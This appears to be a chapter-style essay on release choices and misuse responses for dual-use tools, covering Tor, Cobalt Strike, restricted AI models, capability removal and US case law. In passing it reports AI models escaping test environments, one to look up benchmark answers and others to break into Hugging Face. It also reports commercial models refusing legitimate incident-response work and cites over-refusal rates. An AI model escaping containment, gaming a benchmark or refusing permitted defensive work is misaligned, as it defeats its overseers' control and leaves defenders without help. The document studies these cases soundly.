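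Stopping development would also not shut onion services down quickly or cleanly. The software is open source, so other people could continue it, and existing services would keep running for as long as relays supported them. Without repairs, they would gradually become easier to break into, which would help the police but also governments hunting dissidents. If the Tor Project decided to end onion services, it would do better to announce a date and remove them from the relay software than to leave them running without repairs.

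### What Free changed

Supporters of intervention can point to a provider that did change its design. Free, a French telecommunications company, ran a file-hosting service where anyone could store large files without an account. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in 2021 that its search program had detected 5.4 million images of child abuse or exploitation at more than 760 providers between 2018 and 2020, and that Free hosted nearly half of the images. Barker and colleagues, who work for the Centre, write that Free had been unresponsive to its removal requests, so files often stayed online indefinitely.

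The report attracted international news coverage. Free had ignored private notices for years, but less than a week after they became public, it deleted every file the charity had reported and limited uploads to registered customers of its internet service. This ended anonymous uploads and solved much of the problem.

This doesn't show that the total amount of abuse material fell. In 2024 file hosts still accounted for 93% of the child abuse material found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, so some of Free's uploaders may well have gone elsewhere. But Free, which had hosted nearly half of the detected images, was no longer an easy place to put them.

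Free's solution doesn't transfer directly to Tor. Free already knew its customers from their internet contracts, and anonymity was incidental to storing files. If Tor admitted only people it could identify, it would no longer protect people who need anonymity. Levine and Lynn's proposal to give up one feature and keep the rest would be a closer parallel. But the honest non-customers Free shut out lost a convenience and could store their files with another company, while someone who runs a website that a government wants to find might lose much more.

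Free's example is more useful for the other file hosts. Most of the files that the charity has traced through onion services sit on the ordinary web, and the companies hosting them can delete them and restrict uploads without any change to Tor. These companies are also better placed than the Tor Project to do this, since they can see the reported files and already control who has an account.

### What a notice changes

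Until someone tells a maker about a misuse, a critic who blames the maker for it has to show that a careful maker would have known. After a notice, the harm is foreseen, not just foreseeable. Even if the maker's intentions have not changed, the maker now needs a reason for continuing that holds up with full knowledge of the harm.

Tor's developers knew before the 2024 notices that criminals used onion services. Mathewson wrote in 2014 that any system providing security online will "inevitably see some use by bad people", and saw wider use as the remedy. The notices showed the scale and persistence of the abuse. After ten sets of counts, the Tor Project could hardly treat it as a rare exception, or assume that wider use alone would solve the problem.

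The right response to a notice also depends on its content. Free received reports of particular files and could delete them, so it had no excuse for leaving them up. The charity describes its notices to the Tor Project as counts of services and files, which are a reason to reconsider the design. If the notices listed addresses, the project would have reason to act against those sites, provided it had some way to do so.

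The Tor Project's inability to act is not a complete excuse, because it results from design choices. A bartender who keeps the bar completely dark can't plead that it was impossible to see who was drunk, and has to defend the decision to keep the lights off. The bartender may have a good reason, if being recognised would get some customers killed. Tor's developers could limit their ability to act even more. In 2017 mikeperry suggested treating any blocking software as a test, and strengthening the network until relays that refused requests made no difference to users. If the developers did this now, after the notices, they would be choosing to make intervention harder while knowing how much abuse it might have prevented.

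A maker who is notified of misuse doesn't have to adopt the notifier's solution. The Tor Project may reasonably conclude that a blocklist would endanger more people than it protects, but it then owes a reply to the actual proposal. So far each side has left the design work to the other. In its public statement, the charity asks the Tor Project to explore ways to reduce abuse but doesn't specify any. In 2017 Mathewson invited critics to try designing a censorship tool without the problems he had listed, and alison told the anonymous user that "patches welcome" applied to anyone who could do it safely.

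The Tor Project understands the network far better than a children's charity does, so it should do more of this work. It could try a blocklist on a private test network and publish how long simulated sites stayed reachable, how quickly they recovered after changing address, and how many harmless sites were blocked by mistake. If the sites recovered within hours, the project would have a much stronger reason for refusing to adopt a blocklist than it has given so far. If they lost most of their visitors for good, the project would have to argue that the danger of censorship outweighs a known reduction in abuse.

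## Choosing who gets a security or automation tool, and acting on misuse

Most developers of security and automation tools can choose their users, at least before release. That choice affects how much misuse follows and how much the developer can still do about it. Tor's developers are an exception, because choosing their users would defeat the purpose of the network.

### Six options

| Option | For | Against | Can the maker reverse it? |
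|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Everyone can use, inspect and improve the tool, including people who couldn't pay for it | Misusers get it too and can remove its safeguards | No. The maker can stop updating it but can't recall copies |
| Delayed publication | Defenders get time to prepare | Honest users have to wait, and the delay may be too short to help | Only until the publication date |
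| Vetted sale | The maker knows the buyers and can refuse some | Copies leak, and small or unusual buyers may fail the check | Partly. The maker can end a licence but can't recall pirated copies |
| Hosted access with monitoring | The maker can inspect requests and close accounts | Users have to hand over their data and depend on the maker | Yes, except for what users have already done or copied |
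| Removing a capability | Everyone keeps the rest of the tool | Honest users lose the capability too, and misusers may restore it | The maker can add it back, but can't remove more from copies already downloaded |
| Withholding | Nobody misuses this tool | Nobody benefits from it, and a rival may release a similar one | Yes, at any time, unless somebody steals it |

Developers can combine these options. They can limit a program to users they have checked, which is called vetted access, whether buyers install it or it runs on the developers' servers.

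A developer can nearly always give a tool to more people later, but often can't take it back. The Tabhand example shows what this difference is worth. Publishing the library without a speed limit produced a net gain of $5.0 million a year if 90% of misusers had an equally good substitute, and a net loss of $3.0 million a year if only half did. Suppose the developer thinks these two cases are equally likely and expects people to use the library for ten years.

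- Publishing it now yields $10 million on average, halfway between a gain of $50 million and a loss of $30 million.
- Keeping it private for a year to find out which case is true, then publishing only if the answer is favourable, yields $22.5 million on average, even though the first year brings nothing.
- If the developer could recall every copy after a year, publishing now would yield $23.5 million and be slightly better than waiting.

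In this example, the only reason to wait is that nobody can recall the copies. The argument for waiting also assumes that the developer learns the answer within a year, which is unlikely if the library sits on a hard drive. The developer would learn more from a hosted trial, which would show who tries to misuse the library and, sometimes, where they go after losing their accounts.

Security researchers have long disagreed about when to publish a flaw they find in a product. Supporters of full disclosure publish it at once to force the manufacturer to act. Supporters of responsible disclosure tell the manufacturer privately, agree on time for a repair and publish afterwards. The delay helps because the manufacturer can use it to fix the flaw. Delaying the release of a new bulk-messaging program would help less, since no single company could prepare for it on everybody's behalf.

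AI companies sometimes offer a model on their own servers before publishing its weights, the files that let anyone run it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it was significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest leading models. In August, after the planned publication date, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The eleven days gave outsiders enough time to measure one ability, but not to learn everything important about the model.

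The case for withholding a tool is strongest when it would do severe harm. Happe and colleagues argue that toolmakers should keep a tool private if it helps malicious users much more than defenders, and that nobody should openly publish a model that can sabotage critical infrastructure by itself. Releasing a program but keeping its source code secret gives less protection than withholding the program. Secrecy makes it harder for misusers to work out how to remove the safeguards, but it works less well than it used to because language models can now reconstruct source code from a finished program.

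### The argument over publishing attack tools

Penetration testers traditionally publish the tools they write. Richard Bejtlich criticizes this practice in *Security community tools help intruders*, but he also sets out the testers' case for it. Testers argue that the most capable intruders already have these techniques, so publication mainly shows defenders what is possible. They say that clients learn to defend against a tool when testers use it on them, and that fixing the weaknesses testers find improves security over time. They also argue that nobody can draw a clear line between offensive and defensive tools. Happe and colleagues add that writers on security education think defenders must learn attack techniques to become competent, with safeguards such as supervision and codes of conduct.

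Bejtlich, who built an incident response team at General Electric, accepts these points to varying degrees but thinks testers ignore the harms. The security industry had spent a decade trying to make break-ins more expensive, and public tools save intruders the expense of developing their own. They also make intruders harder to identify, because a tool is a better clue to who broke in when only one group uses it. The most capable groups are few and don't attack everyone, but any petty criminal can use a public tool.

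The testers' claim about capable intruders and Bejtlich's point about petty criminals can both be true. Publishing a tool adds little to the harm done by a state agency that can write its own, but a criminal who can't program may have no substitute. The added harm therefore comes mostly from less skilled attackers, and small organisations that never hire a penetration tester probably bear much of it.

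Bejtlich doubts that much can be done and sees no point in urging testers to keep their work private. Instead, he asks them to publish each new tool with advice on how to detect and block it. This modest request is compatible with every form of release, but publishing such advice was still uncommon years later among researchers who build AI agents for hacking. In Happe and Cito's review, only 15% of papers reported any concrete countermeasure, a category that includes advice of this kind.

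#### What Litvak's map found

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, observed that there was very little evidence for either side of the dispute and tried to provide data (Litvak 2020, *VB2020*).

Litvak wrote a program that compiled dozens of open-source attack libraries into the patterns of machine code they can produce, then searched Intezer's database of malicious software for those patterns. This reveals borrowed code even if attackers don't say where they got it. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), the study checked 80 projects against thousands of samples that security companies had attributed to particular attackers. The study also included 29 script-based tools from the companies' published reports, and Litvak published the results as a map of which groups use which tools.

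Attackers of every level used the tools, from ransomware gangs to government agencies. They most often adopted remote-control programs and small libraries for running code in a computer's memory. Litvak sorted the attackers into three groups. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and forgot to remove incriminating traces. A middle group, mostly cybercriminals, adapted the tools competently. The most sophisticated combined them with tools of their own. Litvak thought criminal gangs had a strong reason to use free tools because they have less money than states, which supports Bejtlich's argument about development costs.

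The map also gave an example of the identification problem. For two years, a group known as Turla had begun its break-ins with Metasploit, the public collection of attacks. If an attempt failed, the victims found only traces of a tool that anyone might have used.

The study is limited as evidence about publication. It shows that attackers use public tools, but not how many attacks would have failed without them. It records which groups used which tools, so a tool used in one break-in may look much like one used in a thousand. The samples came from attackers whom security companies had already caught and described. Litvak acknowledged that the study didn't measure the benefits of publication. Litvak remained ambivalent, but had doubts about large programs that combine everything an intruder needs in one package.

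Litvak's method also supports the other side. Attackers save money by borrowing public code, but defenders can search for the same code patterns to detect attacks. Intezer searched for one popular library and found tools that had gone almost unnoticed and belonged to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

Later reports confirm that the habit has lasted. The *2025 Year in Review* from Recorded Future, which tracks malicious servers, describes widespread use of open-source and pirated malicious software in 2025. It can't settle the dispute either, because it counts what attackers use, not what they would have done without it.

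#### What AI changes

Patrick Fussell, who leads attack simulation at IBM, used to think that sharing techniques among professionals usually did more good than harm. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he doubts that this will stay true for much longer. Applying a published technique used to take skill, because a beginner had to set up a lab and work through failures, which gave defenders time to respond. AI models trained on published research now help beginners skip those steps.

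Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private groups of people who know one another, and sees early signs in conference talks that leave out the code. He accepts that newcomers would find it harder to learn the trade and that companies that rely on public research for their defences would have to find partners. This is one practitioner's forecast, but the mechanism is plausible and weakens the testers' argument, which depends on defenders learning from a publication before unskilled attackers can use it, because AI shortens that interval. Private groups aren't a complete solution, since their members can still leak the work.

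### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is the best-documented case of a company trying to restrict an attack tool to honest users. Penetration testers use this commercial program, released in 2012, to imitate intruders inside a client's network so the client can see whether anyone notices. Fortra, which has owned it since 2020, vets buyers and requires them to accept restrictions on use.

According to Recorded Future, criminals still got the tool by cracking a trial version that anyone could download immediately, and copies appeared on illegal marketplaces. The seller vetted customers but not trial users, so criminals could avoid the check. They also stole and altered older versions of the full program. Britain's National Crime Agency says that pirated copies have been known since the mid-2010s as the "go-to" tool for breaking into networks. The free training guides and videos that came with the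 legal version helped criminals with little skill or money use the pirated one.

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware that relied on pirated copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The attacks led hospitals to cancel procedures and delay chemotherapy. Criminals also used pirated copies against the government of Costa Rica and the Irish health service, and Microsoft saw them used by groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran.

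Defenders who found a Cobalt Strike server often couldn't tell whether it belonged to a criminal or to a tester with a contract. Vetting also made it harder to defend against pirated copies, according to a complaint quoted in Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024). Many security companies believed that the seller's policies left them unable to protect their customers from these copies, and the complaint asked the seller to work more closely with them. A seller who restricts an attack tool should therefore make sure that the people who build defences against it can get it.

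#### The campaign against pirated copies

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among healthcare organisations, to disrupt the servers that criminals ran with pirated copies of Fortra's software. The three could notify internet providers and national emergency response teams, which then took servers offline and cut the criminals' connection to infected computers. Microsoft and Fortra also made copyright claims over the altered software. Microsoft expected the criminals to try again and said the action would not be a one-off.

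Police forces had been investigating since 2021. Europol (2024) describes more than 40 coordination meetings and a shared platform through which companies gave police over 730 reports containing almost 1.2 million technical clues. Between 24 and 28 June 2024, the National Crime Agency led an operation in which police and companies flagged 690 internet addresses to 129 providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline.

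In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The campaign had also seized over 200 internet domains, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. By then, servers stayed online for less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

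The 80% is Fortra's own figure, and the company has an interest in showing that its product is no longer popular with criminals. Neither The Record nor SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years* explains how Fortra counted. The method matters because faster takedowns can lower a count of active servers without stopping any criminals. Suppose criminals set up 100 servers a week. If each stays online for five weeks, 500 are running at any time, and if each lasts one week, only 100 are. The count falls by 80% although criminals set up as many servers as before. Victims would still benefit, since each server would have less time to do harm, but the drop would not show that 80% of the criminals had given up.

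Independent data suggest that some of them switched tools. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, found that between January and June 2026 the number of servers controlling infected computers fell by 30%, and that Sliver overtook Cobalt Strike as the most common program behind them. Sliver is a free, open-source attack simulator, so criminals don't need to pirate it. In Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends*, Cobalt Strike was still among the ten kinds of malicious software that users submitted most often. The campaign probably reduced the use of Cobalt Strike and shifted some of it to a substitute. The fall in the total number of servers is encouraging, but many other things affect it.

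Selling Cobalt Strike only to vetted buyers still had an advantage over publishing it openly, even after it leaked. Criminals who used it without a licence were infringing Fortra's copyright, which gave the company grounds to sue. Developers who release a tool as open source have already given everyone permission to copy it, so they can report crimes committed with it but can't object to the copies.

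### Restricting an AI model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to selected partners, including Amazon Web Services, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic considered it so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that software makers needed time to prepare. The company published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it wasn't offering for sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The programmer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noting that the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

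Mozilla used the head start to look for security flaws in its Firefox browser. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, had already found 22. Using Mythos, Mozilla then found 271 more, which it fixed in one release in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

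Mythos accounted for roughly 308 of the 423 bugs in the April total, or 73%. That includes the 271 and about a third of another 111 that Mozilla found. Outsiders reported the other 41. But the jump from 22 to 271 overstates how much better the restricted model was, because Mozilla had meanwhile built its own system for running models across its code, testing each suspected flaw and passing it to an engineer. The system found serious bugs with public models too.

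"High severity" also sounds worse than it is, because an attacker usually needs several such flaws to take over a computer through Firefox. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found all 271. The model made an existing kind of work far cheaper, and it would have done the same for attackers. Each repair removes a flaw for everyone who updates, so the time Mozilla gained helped Firefox users.

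A restriction like this achieves more the longer competitors take to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable abilities, in the same month. Anthropic's partners lost most of their lead, though OpenAI could still watch for abuse because users could reach the model only through its service. Models with published weights take longer to catch up. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Restricting a model therefore works much like delaying it, and is worth doing if defenders are ready to use those months. A short list of partners also leaves out most of the people who maintain software, including volunteers whose programs many companies rely on.

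Hosted access can end suddenly for everyone, and someone other than the maker may end it. RTHK's *Moonshot hits AI mark with Kimi K3 launch* (2026) reports that in June the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. At least some customers were using Fable again by mid-July. Hosting is safer because a tool can be withdrawn, but a hospital or power company that relies on a hosted tool for its defences can lose them overnight.

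### Removing an ability from a model

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the text and practice tasks used in training, but kept general coding skills. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and once people have downloaded them, the company can't monitor how they use the model or take it back. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

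*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival model with published weights | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, because the score still rose by 47.7 points instead of 57.2. Learning to program well apparently teaches a model much of what it needs for hacking, so a developer can't remove all of its hacking ability and keep its programming ability.

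By Moonshot's standard, the cuts were just enough. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model and given attackers something new. With the cuts it scored 81%, and attackers already had a better free option. This is the argument from substitutes applied to scores, and the baseline can creep upwards in the same way if every company uses it. Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The released model can do much of that work because it kept skills that also let it attack software.

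People who want to misuse a model can also try to restore the ability by training it on the missing material. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering the training data holds up better than any other safeguard so far for models with published weights, but further training can restore nearly all of the lost ability in protein models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that actively suppressing the knowledge during training makes it even harder to restore. A developer can therefore make the ability hard to restore, which will stop many individuals but probably not a government.

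### When safeguards lock out the defender

In an attack lasting from 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions from the attack with leading commercial models, but they blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards couldn't distinguish somebody responding to an attack from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

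Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no stolen passwords left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an attack, but says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Willison (2026), who had supported restricting Mythos, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

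The problem affects more than one company's models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 known software flaws. For each flaw, a model had to explain what was wrong, write a minimal demonstration and build a working attack. The study counted explanations as safe and working attacks as risky, and three security experts sorted the demonstrations by how much work they left for an attacker. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two closed models helped with some risky requests and were poor at telling them from safe ones. The three models with published weights rarely refused anything.

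The experts agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky in only 82% of comparisons, so a model that judged as well as an expert would still make decisions that other experts disputed. The benchmark also counts every working attack as risky, although a penetration tester may have the owner's permission to build one. The software flaw doesn't show whether the tester has permission, and a model given only the request can't check.

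Companies that host models can vet the customer instead of the request. Anthropic has a programme that relaxes the safeguards for verified security workers. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that the programme covers Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5, and that researchers still report refusals on the models it covers. Customers who use Fable 5 must let Anthropic record their conversations and have people review them. This condition is reasonable for detecting misuse, but a company whose attack log contains its customers' passwords may be unable to accept it.

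Refusals can hurt honest users more than attackers. An honest user who needs an answer within hours may have no time to find another model, while an attacker who plans ahead can use one that never refuses. A provider with strict safeguards should therefore let defenders verify themselves before an emergency, and have someone available to lift a block during one. Hosting companies could also make recording sensitive data less risky by deleting it soon after review.

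### A response plan

Before release, developers should write down how they will respond to misuse, because having users, income and a reputation will make it harder to restrict the tool later. Suppose Tabhand's developer publishes the browser library for free with a default speed limit, but runs the AI mode on a server that requires an account. The developer can then suspend accounts or switch off the AI mode, but can't block people from using the library or switch it off.

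#### What to watch

The developer needs a sign that would reveal each misuse on Tabhand's list. For the AI mode, the developer can look for accounts that fill in sign-up forms under many names, or that check one person's pages day and night. The developer should keep only the records needed to spot these signs and delete them on a fixed schedule, since a log of everything users do would be dangerous if it leaked.

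The library sends no usage data back, so the developer has to look for misuse in other places, such as website owners' complaints and advertisements for programs built on the library. Fortra's continuing work on Cobalt Strike is a good model. According to SecurityWeek, the company traces unauthorised copies to their origin, sends notices until the copies disappear, and keeps checking whether they come back. It also changes the product to block the methods criminals used to crack it.

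Takedown counts measure the developer's effort. To learn whether harm is falling, the developer should also track independent figures, such as Spamhaus's data on malicious servers, and check whether misusers have moved to rival tools.

#### Who receives reports

The developer should publish one address for reports of misuse, open to people who have never used Tabhand, because most victims won't be customers. A named person should read the reports, with a named substitute for holidays. These reports need a separate queue from ordinary bug reports, or a message from somebody in danger could be missed in a flood of bug reports like the one that overwhelmed cURL.

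Some reports need a faster response than others. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through several of its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day. A volunteer can't respond that quickly to every complaint, but can promise to read reports about personal safety daily and the rest weekly. If nobody can keep to that schedule for the AI mode, the developer shouldn't run it.

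#### What triggers a restriction

The thresholds below are the developer's guesses and should change with experience.

| Sign | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| One account fills in sign-up forms under more than 20 names in a day | Suspend the account and ask the user to explain | Close it and warn the companies whose forms it used |
| Somebody reports that a former partner is watching them | Read the report the same day and ask the victim what would be safe | Close the account and limit repeated checks of one person's pages for everyone |
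| The AI mode deletes a clerk's records | Require confirmation before any deletion, for all users | Switch off the AI mode until a repair passes testing |
| The company supplying the AI model replaces it | Repeat the safety tests before users get the new model | Go back to the old model, or switch off the AI mode |
| Somebody sells a ticket-buying program built on the library | Tell ticket sites how to recognise it, and ask the shop to remove it | Repeat the notices and release new features only in the hosted version |
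| A similar library disappears, leaving misusers with fewer substitutes | Recalculate Tabhand's net effect | Tighten the default speed limit in new versions |

The former partner's account is an exception to the rule of suspending first. Closing it could reveal that the victim has complained, much as a warning feature may have alerted some stalkers to detection software, so the timing has to depend on the victim's safety. The developer can preserve the evidence in the meantime.

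Developers should respond to misuse with the narrowest measure that would work, usually by restricting one account first, then one feature, then the whole service. A single case of severe harm should be enough to switch off the AI mode if the developer can't stop the harm in any narrower way.

The person on duty should be able to switch the AI mode off alone, and two people should have to agree before it comes back on. False alarms are tolerable. Even if the AI mode produced all of Tabhand's $7.0 million a year in marginal benefit to honest users, switching it off for a day would cost them about $19,000, slightly less than the harm that one average misuser does in a year. This wouldn't hold for a tool that hospitals depend on, whose users need advance notice and a way to keep working.

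Withdrawing the library would achieve much less, because existing copies would keep working without security fixes and anyone could publish a modified version. It would usually be better for the developer to keep fixing it, leave out new features that help misusers, and give website owners free advice on recognising and blocking it. Withdrawal makes sense if nearly all new downloads come from misusers who have no good alternative, as might happen with Ana's anonymity program once the journalists had left.

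The developer should also let suspended users appeal to somebody who didn't make the original decision, and record how many appeals succeed. If half succeed, the threshold is probably too strict and is wrongly suspending the clerks and testers Tabhand is meant for.

The plan is worth rehearsing once before release, using an invented complaint that arrives on a Saturday night. Hugging Face was already analysing an attack when it learned that its preferred models would refuse to help.

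## What the law asks about intent, knowledge and foreseeability

Tabhand's developer may have no legal duty to write a response plan like this. Laws differ on how much a toolmaker must do about other people's misuse. Under US copyright law, a toolmaker is not liable merely for knowing that some users infringe. Some criminal offences require only knowledge or belief. European product rules cover misuse the maker never thought of. Export controls depend largely on what an item is and where it is going.

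### Copyright: encouraging misuse or merely knowing about it

In 1984 the US Supreme Court decided a case that film companies had brought against Sony over the Betamax, an early video recorder. People could use it lawfully to watch a programme later or illegally to make copies for sale. A lower court had held Sony liable, partly because infringement was a major use of the machine. The Supreme Court reversed because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and it did not require the lawful uses to outweigh the unlawful ones. By this standard Tabhand would be acceptable even if it did more harm than good, since clerks and website testers use it heavily.

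The Court added a second test in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software that also had lawful uses. The companies had promoted the software to people who used earlier piracy services, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more as use increased. The Court held that a company can be liable if it takes active steps to encourage infringement. Failing to filter would not have been enough by itself to make the companies liable.

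The *Grokster* test resembles Uniacke's question of whether a plan would still succeed without the harm, because the companies' business depended on infringers. But the test requires outward acts. A court applying it would have evidence against Ben if he advertised his anonymity program to fraudsters, but would treat him like Ana if he only hoped that they would find it.

The Supreme Court considered the question of knowledge in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al*, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox provides internet connections to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices of connections used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it closed only 32 for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the music companies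 $1 billion.

The Supreme Court reversed the finding of liability. A provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

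This standard is far more lenient than Uniacke's account, under which people are accountable if they provide the means for a harm they could reasonably foresee. Notices give a maker a stronger moral reason to act, but here they made no legal difference. One argument for leniency is that Cox knew which connection was used but not who used it, so closing the account could have cut off a whole household or a coffee shop's customers.

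Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She pointed out that it would protect a provider that sold a connection to a customer who admitted that a competitor had cut him off for years of piracy. She would have left open liability for aiding and abetting, which requires intent to help the wrongdoer succeed. Courts can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge. If someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, a court can treat the giver as having intended to aid the shooting, even if the giver did not want anyone shot.

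Her view conflicts with the doctrine of double effect, under which even a harm that is certain to occur can be an unintended side effect. Her view would still rarely apply to toolmakers, because the knowledge has to be specific. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court accepted that gun makers knew some dealers were selling illegally, but Mexico had not identified particular sales that the makers had tried to help. Similarly, Tor's developers know that crime happens on the network but not who commits it. A company that learns that a particular customer is using its AI agent to commit fraud is in a weaker legal position.

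Another form of copyright liability, called vicarious liability, doesn't require intent and applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to supervise. Cox was not vicariously liable either, because an appeals court found that it did not profit directly from infringement. Control and profit, which increase a maker's moral responsibility, can therefore matter in law as well.

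In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann imagines lawyers citing *Cox* in disputes over AI systems that cause harm nobody intended. But the ruling concerns only copyright. If an AI agent damaged a clinic's records, the clinic would more likely sue the maker for negligence, and the court would ask whether the maker took reasonable care.

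### Criminal law: the Tornado Cash case

Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, keeps a public record of every payment. Anyone who learns which address belongs to a person can see that person's payments to and from it. Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, breaks the link between the address that sends money and the one that later receives it:

1. A user pays a standard amount, such as 10 units of the currency, into a shared pool, along with a scrambled version of a secret number.
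2. Other people pay in the same amount, so the deposits look alike.
3. Later, the user gives a new address for the withdrawal and supplies a mathematical proof of knowing the secret behind one of the deposits. The proof doesn't reveal which one.
4. The program checks the proof, makes sure that nobody has already used that secret, and pays out.

If 500 people have paid into the pool, an observer who knows nothing else can't tell which of them made a given withdrawal. As with Tor, honest users and criminals make each other harder to identify. The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the public record that run automatically, so the developers never held users' money. Roman Storm, one of three founders, argued in a motion described by DLA Piper (2024) that he had given up the keys to the software in May 2020. Prosecutors stressed the founders' continued involvement. According to the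 IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted of knowingly transmitting criminal proceeds* (2025), the founders paid for important infrastructure, promoted the service and made more than $12 million from it.

#### What prosecutors had to prove

The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) lists three charges against Storm, all for conspiracy. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that he had joined an agreement to commit each crime. The required state of mind differed between the counts, as Venable's *Cryptocurrency Victory Amid a Shifting Political Environment* (2025) discusses.

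| Conspiracy charge | What Storm had to know or intend, in outline | Maximum sentence | Jury, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | To join in transactions that he knew involved criminal money and were designed to hide its source or ownership | 20 years | Deadlocked |
| Operating an unlicensed money transmitting business | To join in running a business that moved money he knew came from crime | 5 years | Guilty |
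| Violating US sanctions | To break the sanctions wilfully, knowing that this was unlawful | 20 years | Deadlocked |

Prosecutors dropped the failure-to-register part of the second charge before the trial, though the charge's name suggests missing paperwork. According to the DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), an account by an advocacy group, the conviction rests on section 1960(b)(1)(C) of the federal criminal code. This covers businesses that move money the defendant knows came from crime, or money meant to support crime.

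According to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), both sides accepted that Storm had not laundered money himself, that he had learned that criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that some people used it lawfully. They disagreed about whether he had willingly taken part. Prosecutors said he kept operating and promoting the service and rejected strong safeguards because he wanted the profits. They emphasised money from the Ronin hack, which the FBI had publicly attributed to North Korea's Lazarus Group. Storm's lawyers compared the software to a VPN or a hammer and pointed out that the developers had tried to block users in some places.

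The jury may have agreed that Storm knew about the criminal money but disagreed about whether he meant to help launder it. This would fit the verdict, but juries don't give reasons, and a deadlock is not an acquittal. In a motion filed on 30 September 2025, Storm's lawyers asked the judge to acquit him, arguing that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it. Judge Katherine Polk Failla has said that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play". The motion is pending, and the retrial on the other two charges is due to begin on 26 April 2027.

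Storm's argument resembles the reasoning in *Cox*, but *Cox* was a copyright case and did not interpret this criminal statute. The facts also differ, because Cox had discouraged infringement, while prosecutors say Storm promoted the service after learning how criminals used it. If the conviction stands, an operator who knows that criminal money is moving through a service could face much greater legal risk than one who knows that users are pirating music.

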